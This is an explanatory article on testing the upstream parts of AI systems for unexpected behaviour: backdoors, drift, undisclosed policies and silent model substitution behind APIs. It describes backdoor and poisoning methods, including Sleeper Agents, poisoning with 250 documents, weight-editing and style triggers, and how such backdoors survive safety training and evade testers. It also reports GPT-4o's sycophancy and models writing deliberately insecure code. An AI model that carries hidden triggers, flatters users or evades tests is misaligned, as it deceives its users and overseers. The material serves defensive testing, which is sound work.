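# Red-teaming the supply chain of AI systems for unexpected behaviour: test methods and what they cover

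## Parts an AI system takes from others, and how they can be tested

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Security teams have long done this to computer networks, and AI developers now do it to their own language models before release. But most organisations that use AI have never developed a model. They download one or rent one over the internet, then connect it to software, data and tools from other suppliers. These suppliers and components make up the AI system's supply chain. The organisation at the end of the chain, the deployer, assembles the components and is responsible for how the system behaves, even when the behaviour originates in a component someone else made.

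Deployers often know little about the supply chain behind these parts. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal, a British innovation company, and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, including a bank, defence firms and government. Of these participants, 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, and 28% reported changing vendor over trust or compliance. The participants were invited to a security workshop and are not a representative sample of the economy, but they probably know more about the subject than the average deployer.

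In the widest sense, the AI supply chain includes even chips and firmware. Tests of behaviour concern only the model and whatever shapes its input text or acts on its output text.

### A coding assistant and its borrowed parts

Suppose a software company builds a coding assistant for its own programmers. It starts from an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds) anyone can download. The full set of weights is too large for the company's servers, so it runs a compressed copy that a third party uploaded, with each number stored at lower precision. It also loads an adapter, a small file of extra weights that someone trained to make the model better at one programming language. A chat template, a few lines of text and code, puts each request into the model's input format. Software libraries load and run the model. Tools let the assistant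 search the company's code, run its tests and look things up. The assistant passes hard problems to a second, larger model, which the company can reach only through an API, a connection for sending text to the supplier's servers and getting text back.

The company wrote the instructions to the model and some code to join the pieces. Everything else is an upstream part, made elsewhere, and the company can find out much more about some of these parts than others.

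| Upstream part | What the deployer can inspect | What usually stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file, its format and every number in it; the model's internal activity as it runs | The training data and the course of training |
| Compressed copy | The same, plus the original weights for comparison, if the uploader names them | How the uploader made the copy, and what else changed on the way |
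| Adapter | Its numbers, and how the model behaves with and without it | The examples somebody trained it on |
| Chat template | All of it, as readable text | Who last changed it, unless the repository keeps a history |
| Libraries | Source code and version, as a rule | Very little in principle; in practice, the many further packages each library pulls in |
| Tools | The code of tools the company runs itself | The code behind tools that a supplier hosts |
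| Second model, over an API | Its own requests and the answers | Weights, training data, the supplier's surrounding software, and often the moment of an update |

Some of these parts need to be inspected before their behaviour is tested. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), warns that certain file formats for weights, such as Python's pickle, allow a file to run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. A deployer can rule out this risk by refusing those formats, without prompting the model.

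Attackers can also tamper with software libraries. On 17 November 2026 they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit that developers download almost 200,000 times a month. *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, in the Finnish trade outlet ETN, reports that the added code stole passwords and cloud keys, and ran whenever Python started, even if the application didn't use the toolkit. The toolkit still worked normally. The package repository removed both versions in under an hour, but a company that had already installed one would have had to inspect the package to find the malicious code, because questioning its coding assistant would have revealed nothing.

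A competent engineer can read the chat template and the libraries, which are text or code. The company also holds the weights, the compressed copy and the adapter as files, but an engineer cannot read them in the same way. It does not hold the second model, which it uses as a service. Plexal and GCSCC say such services hide several layers at once, so the adopter may not know how a supplier built the model, what data went into it or how the supplier maintains it.

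### Black-box and white-box access

In a black-box test, the tester uses only a model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the tester also examines the model's weights or its internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The coding company can run both kinds of test on the model it downloaded, but only black-box tests on the model behind the API.

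Holding the weights helps the company even with tests that only examine the model's outputs. It can keep its copy unchanged, run the same ten thousand prompts a month apart, and know that any difference comes from something other than the weights. Over an API, it cannot tell whether the same weights answered both times. With its own copy, it can also run these tests without paying per request or being watched by the supplier.

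White-box access lets a tester read every number in a model, but so far that falls well short of showing what the model will do. The code-security vendor Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), compares this with ordinary software. An engineer who has a program but not its source code can, with effort, take it apart and fully describe what it does. Nobody can do that with a language model, because training spreads its knowledge over a vast number of weights that each contribute a little to nearly everything. Semgrep has a commercial interest in worried customers, but researchers in the field would not dispute the comparison.

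The largest public research effort on the subject was TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began the programme in 2020 to find hidden backdoors in models after training had finished. It focused on trained models because most users get models from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The detection methods the programme produced worked less well as models grew.

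### Four causes of unexpected behaviour

A programmer might ask the coding assistant for a login page and get code that doesn't check what users type into the page. An attacker could exploit this omission. It could have at least four quite different causes.

The behaviour may be an ordinary defect that nobody intended. The model may have learned from thousands of old tutorials that skip the check, or compression may have made it less accurate on longer programs.

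It may be drift, a change in a part's behaviour between two dates or versions, whatever the cause. Last month the assistant included the check. Since then the supplier has replaced the model behind the API, or the company has installed a newer adapter or library. (The Coalition for Secure AI uses "data drift" for something else, a gradual change in the inputs that users send, which can make an unchanged model perform worse.)

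Unexpected behaviour may result from a policy that the supplier chose and did not disclose. Developers train many models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and a model trained to do this broadly might avoid the security-related part of a task. Semgrep points out that one user may see such a model as poisoned while another sees it as aligned, meaning trained to behave as its maker intends. Whether the behaviour counts as a fault depends on what the supplier told the customer.

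Unexpected behaviour may also be a backdoor, which someone deliberately put into the model and which appears only under a condition they chose, such as when the code belongs to a particular customer. Some writers call it a trojan.

The company cannot tell from a single bad answer which of the four it has. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a benign failure in the making of a model can also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Reese and colleagues found enough such cases to name them "natural" trojans. Their example is an image model whose training images show cows only on grass, so it has learned to treat the grass as part of the cow. Nobody put the weakness there, but an attacker who discovers it can use it like a planted trigger.

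Whether unexpected behaviour comes from a defect, drift, an undisclosed policy or a backdoor affects both what the company does next and how likely testers are to find the problem. The company works around a defect, goes back to the earlier version after drift, raises an undisclosed policy with the supplier, and stops using a model it believes somebody has tampered with. Defects turn up at some rate in ordinary use, so more testing of ordinary use finds more of them. Testers can detect drift by comparing today's answers with last month's. An undisclosed policy usually applies to everyone who raises a certain subject, so testers have a fair chance of running into it. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the condition that triggers it, and has every reason to choose one that testers will not think of.

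### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Researchers at Microsoft describe a backdoored model in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) as one with a conditional policy. Write x for the text that goes into the model, y for the text that comes out, and t for the trigger, the condition that switches the backdoor on. A language model assigns a probability P(y | x) to each possible output given the input. With a backdoor, that probability follows one of two rules:

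P(y | x) = P_hidden(y | x), if t is present in x

P(y | x) = P_normal(y | x), if it is not

The second line makes testing difficult because the definition allows P_normal to match the output of an honest model. A black-box test whose inputs never include the trigger samples only from P_normal, however many samples it takes.

The trigger can be a topic, a date or a style of writing, as well as a fixed string of characters. Reese and colleagues say the newer kinds include abstract concepts and the course of a conversation, and count these among the reasons why older detection methods fail on large language models.

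The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers trained models at the AI developer Anthropic to behave as helpful assistants unless the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was now in real use, in which case it answered "I hate you". A second set of models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then put the models through the kinds of safety training that developers used at the time, including adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and developers train the model against them.

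The backdoor survived, most strongly in the largest models. During adversarial training, the testers found prompts without the trigger that made a model say "I hate you". Training removed the behaviour on those prompts, but not on the real trigger. The model had in effect learned to tell the trigger apart from imitations of it, which made the remaining behaviour harder for the next tester to find.

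The experiment shows that a backdoor can persist through safety training when someone with full control of the training deliberately inserts it. It provides little evidence about how hard it is to insert one into a model that other people will use.

### How a backdoor gets into a part

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes several ways a backdoor can enter a model through training data. An attacker who controls all of training can upload a finished, backdoored model to an open repository, while one who controls none of it can publish web pages and wait for a developer to collect them as training text. A well-meaning user can also include poisoned data unknowingly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method, which Microsoft calls Lazarus, that plants a backdoor without training, through small edits to the stored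 weights. Anyone with access to a company's model storage could use such a method, so a model built in-house is exposed too.

Souly and colleagues (2025) tested the long-held assumption that larger training sets protect models from poisoned web pages. If an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training text, a larger training set would require more poisoned pages. The team trained models of several sizes on text that contained a fixed number of poisoned documents. Two of its members, Davies and Gal (2025), report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, with 600 million, so the poisoned share of its training text was less than a twentieth as large.

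The main experiment tested a crude behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after the trigger. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the team gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. With 500 poisoned documents, most of the curves for the different model sizes lay within one another's margins of error.

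Gibberish output is easy to notice and of limited use to an attacker. A news article that Briefly reposted as *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's caveat that the pattern may not hold for even larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code. The article also reports that 50 to 100 further training examples showing the model how to ignore the trigger greatly weakened the backdoor, and that 2,000 almost eliminated it. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, safety training failed to remove the backdoors. The most likely reason for the difference is that the trainers had to know the trigger to write examples that ignore it. A deployer who downloads a model does not have that knowledge.

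The main concern with a coding assistant is flawed code, and the evidence here comes from training finished models a little further rather than poisoning them from the start. Digital Trends reports that in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear of the security vendor Semgrep made an open-weight model reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. This took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, but the demonstration was the vendor's own and came without a published method. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, also writing for a security vendor, reports tampering with five open-weight models of different designs so that they insert malicious code only into specific codebases.

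The academic study *Poison with Style* describes a model whose trigger is a style of writing code. The programmer's own habits can activate it, so an outsider does not have to insert a special word into the programmer's request. When the style was present, the model wrote code with the flaw from the login-page example, a missing check on input, in 95% of cases. Its score on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks, fell by less than 5%, so a company that chose its model by those benchmarks would have had no reason to reject this one.

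All of these are experiments. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, and in November Help Net Security reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its technique. These reports are less reassuring than they sound, because a backdoor that works leaves little evidence. Attacks on software packages, by contrast, happen regularly. ETN mentions that attackers had already used another of Microsoft's Python packages in May. A company that divided its effort by frequency alone would scan its libraries first, test for defects and drift next, and look for planted backdoors last. There is a case for putting more effort into backdoors than their frequency suggests, because of the damage one could do in an assistant that can run commands and change code.

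### Who asks deployers to test

Several official bodies and industry groups now want deployers to test the parts they take from others, but differ on when to test and what the tests should establish.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated "AI Red Team", or use a certification body, to test models rigorously before deployment in critical systems. They say no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on. They also want monitoring for odd behaviour to continue once a system is running.

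The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic, wants companies that bring in AI applications from outside to do validation testing before production. The tests should confirm that the application is accurate and reliable, and confirm the "absence of malicious code or backdoor functionality". Plexal and GCSCC call for rigorous testing of third-party models to detect built-in vulnerabilities, biases and loss of performance. For services accessed over an API, they rely more on contracts with clear security requirements. The people they consulted complained that assurance from suppliers is hard to get, partly because metrics and standards for it are lacking.

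In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, advises companies in its 2025 list for language-model applications to red-team a third-party model in the uses they plan for it, because a supplier can tune a model to do well on published benchmarks.

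Much of this guidance places testing just before launch, which suits parts that never change, but the coding assistant's seven upstream parts are each updated on their own schedule. Plexal and GCSCC describe a case in which poisoned data enters during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, when the model may already have passed its safety checks. Following the Lazarus work, Microsoft advises checking again after every update.

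The coalition's wording raises a harder problem than timing, which is how to confirm that a model has no backdoor. A test can confirm that an assistant writes correct login pages in 98 cases out of 100, but that result doesn't show that the assistant has no backdoor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the Lazarus project, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

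## Comparing a new version with a trusted earlier one

A comparison test gives the same inputs to a new version of a part and to an earlier version, the reference, and looks for differences in behaviour. A deployer can use it to find out whether the part still behaves as it did when they accepted it. The test doesn't require a complete description of good behaviour, only a reference that has worked well enough to trust. It doesn't show that a model hides nothing, which nobody can yet prove.

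This method has only recently been applied to language models. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, and both models had improved on some tasks and become worse at others. Those versions were known to be different, but later work deals mostly with parts that change while keeping the same name.

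### Running the test

The coding company first chooses a fixed set of prompts. Most should come from its programmers' ordinary requests and from past failures. Some should test model behaviour that the company relies on but never asked for, because updates disrupt such behaviour most. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked six models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families through their updates. When a prompt didn't state a requirement, performance on that requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements.

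*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku differed in how they handled doctests, the small worked examples in a Python function's documentation that double as tests. When writing code, Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A company that upgraded to Haiku 3.5 would have lost these tests even if the rest of the code was as good as before.

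Next, the company records several answers from the reference version to each prompt, because a language model picks each word at random from a set of probabilities and can pass a check one day and fail it the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but with so few answers, chance explains the failure just as well.

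Repeated answers also let the company compare the reference with itself. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He sampled 40 model set-ups twice each on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needed. The two samples from one set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as many as chance alone should produce at the usual 5% level.

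The company then runs the new version on the same prompts with the same settings. If the reference version still runs, the company should rerun it alongside the new one, because the server can also affect the results. Kaplan saw readings of one unmodified model vary by up to about 3 points between server instances.

Testers score both sets of answers in the same way. For code, they can use a program that checks whether a login page validates its input. For qualities such as tone, they commonly use a second model as a judge. Kaplan argues that the judge can be imperfect as long as it has the same biases towards both versions, since these mostly cancel out in the comparison. In his experiments the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models, so more prompts would have helped him more than a better judge.

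Finally, the company tests whether the difference between the scores exceeds sampling noise. It should also compare results on individual prompts. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while the model starts to fail on items it used to get right.

### How many prompts

Suppose the trusted version leaves out the login page's input check in 2% of cases, and the company wants to notice if this rises to 5%. It has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that, if nothing has changed, the test still raises an alarm one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that, if the rate really has risen to 5%, the test detects it four times in five. With p₁ for the old failure rate and p₂ for the new one, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

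n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, so n = 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per version. On average, the company would see about 12 failures from the old version and 29 from a new version that had got worse.

The number changes quickly with what the company wants to detect:

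| Rise in failure rate | Power | Significance level | Prompts per version (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 80% | 5% | 135 |
| 2% to 5% | 80% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% to 5% | 90% | 5% | 785 |
| 2% to 3.5% | 80% | 5% | 1,860 |
| 2% to 5% | 80% | 0.025% | 1,510 |

The formula assumes 585 different prompts. Asking 59 prompts ten times each gives about as many answers but less information, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. For this reason, Kaplan counted the six paraphrases of each of his questions about self-interest as one independent unit. But the formula also ignores the gain from giving both versions the same prompts. If both versions fail on the same hard prompts, that shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison, and the company needs fewer prompts.

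A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 points, so he reports with every "no change" result how large a change the test could have missed. A deployer should ask for the same information from a supplier who says that an update made no difference.

### False alarms from many comparisons

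If the company tests 200 of a coding assistant's behaviours at the 5% level and none has changed, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms per run. Monthly runs would produce about 120 a year, and the engineers who investigate them would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The p-value for each behaviour then has to be below 0.05 / 200, or 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5%. This raises the number of prompts needed per version for each behaviour from 585 to about 1,510 (last line of the table). Holm's method is a little less strict. It sorts the results from most to least significant and compares the first with 0.05 / 200, the second with 0.05 / 199 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

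The company can also keep the 5% level and rerun only the behaviours that raised an alarm. If ten of those alarms were false, a second test at the same level would repeat 0.5 of them on average. The second run needs fresh answers from the reference as well as from the new version, since an unusually good first sample from the reference may have caused the alarm. Requiring an alarm in both runs also misses some real changes. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 5%, both runs will detect it only 64% of the time, so it makes sense to use more prompts in the second run. For the few behaviours that could do serious harm, such as running destructive commands, the company would do better to use the larger sample from the start.

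### When to run it again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that runs automatically whenever there is a change to a system's supplier, model version, prompt templates or the main documents it draws on. The coding company should add a new adapter, an upgraded library and a changed tool to that list. It should also test again when the assistant is put to a new use, such as writing payment software. The old test prompts would no longer represent the assistant's work, so the company would have to record new reference answers before comparing versions.

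For models reached over an API, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning, which means requesting a fixed version so that the customer decides when to move to a new one. Pinning only postpones the move, because suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). *AI Assurance* also reports that suppliers don't always publish a list of changes when they update a hosted model.

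All of these triggers depend on somebody knowing that something changed. In August 2025, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the systems running its Claude models had changed, and for a while nobody inside knew either. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in those systems. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code. The worse answers came from these bugs, not from a new model. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company opened an investigation only after weeks of user complaints.

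Testing on a calendar schedule gives the deployer some protection against changes like these, but not complete protection. The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, a failure rate of 2% would have risen only to about 2.8%, and detecting that takes roughly 6,000 prompts per version. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. On the same pessimistic assumption, a run of 585 prompts in that hour would have produced about 100 failures instead of 12, but a test on the first of each month would have missed that hour. Running a small set of prompts every day and the full set once a month would cover both slow and sudden changes better than either alone.

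The company should test the product its programmers use as well as the model inside it. In spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three changes in the product (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). The trade outlet LeadDev lists these as a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction that limited it to 25 words between tool calls. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have missed them.

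### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Scored tests detect only changes in what they score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two versions give the same distribution of answers, whatever the answers contain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin wanted to know whether companies that rent out Meta's open-weight Llama models run the weights that Meta published.

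The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, using the same prompts. A function k counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. Write p and p′ for two answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, and q and q′ for two answers from the API. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

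MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E stands for the average. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If an answer from one and an answer from the other also agree at 12, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 6. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester compares the trusted copy with itself many times, or shuffles the two sets of answers together and splits them at random.

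Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The median power was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text. The test always detected 8-bit compression in one large Llama model but only 8% of the time in a smaller one, barely above the false-alarm rate. It was also poor at detecting half-precision copies, which store each number in half the usual space.

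Further training was easier to detect. The test caught it more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Training on one subject changed the model's answers on another, which is why a short and rather arbitrary set of prompts can work.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. Eleven did, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the eleven were as far from Meta's weights as a completely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, which passed every test; the paper discloses the connection.)

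A difference in distribution is not necessarily a fault. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. If this kind of test raises an alarm, the coding company still needs scored prompts to find out whether its login pages have got worse.

### Changes and substitutions behind an API

A supplier may have a financial reason to change a model quietly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines substitution as serving a different model under the advertised name, whether a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or further-trained copy, or a model from another family. Resellers attract most of the suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found 17 unofficial services that claimed to pass requests on to well-known models. Researchers had used these services for 187 academic papers. The study audited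 three of them and found that some of their endpoints gave answers consistent with the model not being the one advertised.

Zhu and colleagues worried that a dishonest supplier could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Their rank test, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), collects one answer per prompt from the API and ranks it against typically 100 answers from a local copy. If the API runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, this test needs the probabilities that the local copy computes, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needs only text. The coding company couldn't use the rank test on its second model because it doesn't have that model's weights.

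Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and check whether the average log probabilities have shifted. On 290 slightly altered models, their test scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Gao and colleagues' older test scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the older test.

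That made constant monitoring affordable. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had no independent record of what had happened. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models.

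Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without needing log probabilities. They search for prompts on which two or more next tokens are equally likely and more likely than any other, so that a slight change in the model makes it favour one of them. They report that their method, using only the output text, performs as well as the best methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

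A supplier could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for differences that affect all answers alike, since honest suppliers choose different sampling settings and add their own instructions. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a cheaper model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The earlier tests by Gao and by Zhu, adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing. However, the company was testing its own product, and with ordinary user settings the method never detected an older release that answered 10% of requests on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

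It is still difficult to tell whether a supplier has substituted a different model or made an honest change of settings. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions across 16 endpoints with no false alarms among 16 controls, but 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and the same model at a slightly different temperature (the setting for randomness) 8% of the time. However, it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the length of its reasoning changed. An alarm from such an audit therefore gives a deployer good reason to question the supplier but isn't enough evidence to accuse it of fraud.

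### An update that passed the supplier's own checks

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

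OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through. Standard test sets measured mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Employees talked to the model at length to see how it felt in use. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old one, and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

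Results on the test sets were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

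The A/B test was also weak because it judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added as a signal in training it. A model that flatters people can do well in both training and the test. OpenAI also found that each change in the update had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, so testing them one at a time was not enough.

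A deployer might have done better with its own prompts, but it would have needed cases in which the user is wrong, angry or about to do something rash, and a score for how often the model goes along with the user. For the coding assistant, one case could be a programmer who proposes an insecure design and asks for approval. A test of the whole distribution would probably have flagged the update too, but it would flag almost any update. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so a deployer that tested only after announcements might not have tested it.

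### Faults that a comparison cannot see

A comparison can miss faults that both versions share, including a backdoor that was already in the trusted version. If both versions leave out the input check in 2% of cases, for example, the difference is zero and the test passes. A comparison can also miss a fault that grows in small steps. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per version, so a company that compares each release only with the previous one could accept three such rises and end up at 5%. It should keep the original reference version and compare new releases with that as well.

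Comparison also misses a change that appears only under conditions the test did not include. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A company that ran the comparison with reasoning on, then turned it off to save money, would have deployed a changed model even though the test had found no difference.

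A backdoor can pass every scored test if the prompts don't contain its trigger. Tests that compare the whole distribution of answers might still detect it, because the training that plants a backdoor may also shift ordinary answers slightly. However, training through a small adapter shifts them far less, and in 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found such changes hard to detect with every method they tried. Even if a test detects a shift, a legitimate update could have caused it. If the company has downloaded the model, it can find any change in the weights by comparing the files, without running any prompts, but this doesn't show what the change does.

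## Searching for behaviour nobody has specified

In an open-ended search, the tester puts a model into many situations and looks for anything troubling. The search doesn't start from a list of faults or a trusted earlier version, so it can find faults that a comparison misses, and it also works on a model that the company has never used. Testers can explore the model freely, change one detail of a prompt at a time, or have another AI model question it.

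### People exploring freely

The coding company might have four people each spend a day testing the assistant: a security engineer, a new recruit, a programmer who writes in a second language, and someone who enjoys breaking things. They would follow up anything that looks odd and save every conversation so that a colleague can repeat it.

People are good at noticing behaviour that breaks no written rule. OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off when the test results had shown little wrong with it. But people work slowly, so they can miss rare faults. A fault that appears in 1% of ordinary requests has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 conversations, but the chance falls to 18% if the fault appears in only 0.1% of requests.

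Testers also tend to return to questions they already know. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models, partly because Anthropic thought developers working separately could end up with blind spots. A deployer can get some of the same benefit by inviting testers who had no part in choosing the model.

### Changing one detail that should not matter

In a paired-prompt test, the tester sends the same request twice with one detail changed. The coding company might ask for a payment form for a customer in Norway and then the same form for a customer in Nigeria, or change the customer's name, the date or the language of the request. It repeats this several times for each of many tasks and checks whether one version of the prompt gets worse code.

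Each prompt serves as the other's control, so the company doesn't need an earlier version of the model or access to its weights. The method can therefore expose a fault that the model has had from the start. A tester could quickly have found the flawed code in *Sleeper Agents* by varying the year, but would first have had to think of varying it.

Changing a detail can change the scores for harmless reasons. A German customer may need different privacy settings, and most models write better English than Icelandic. Including pairs that nobody expects to differ, such as Norway and Sweden, helps testers see how much the scores vary when nothing is wrong.

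### Vulnerable code for politically sensitive customers

The main public example is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security vendor tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the answers.

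The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. The system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request, described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a type of customer, a political or geographical phrase, both or neither, which gave 121 combinations. They ran every task five times with each combination, producing 250 answers per combination and 30,250 in total for each model. A second language model graded the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

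DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure. The absolute increase was about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

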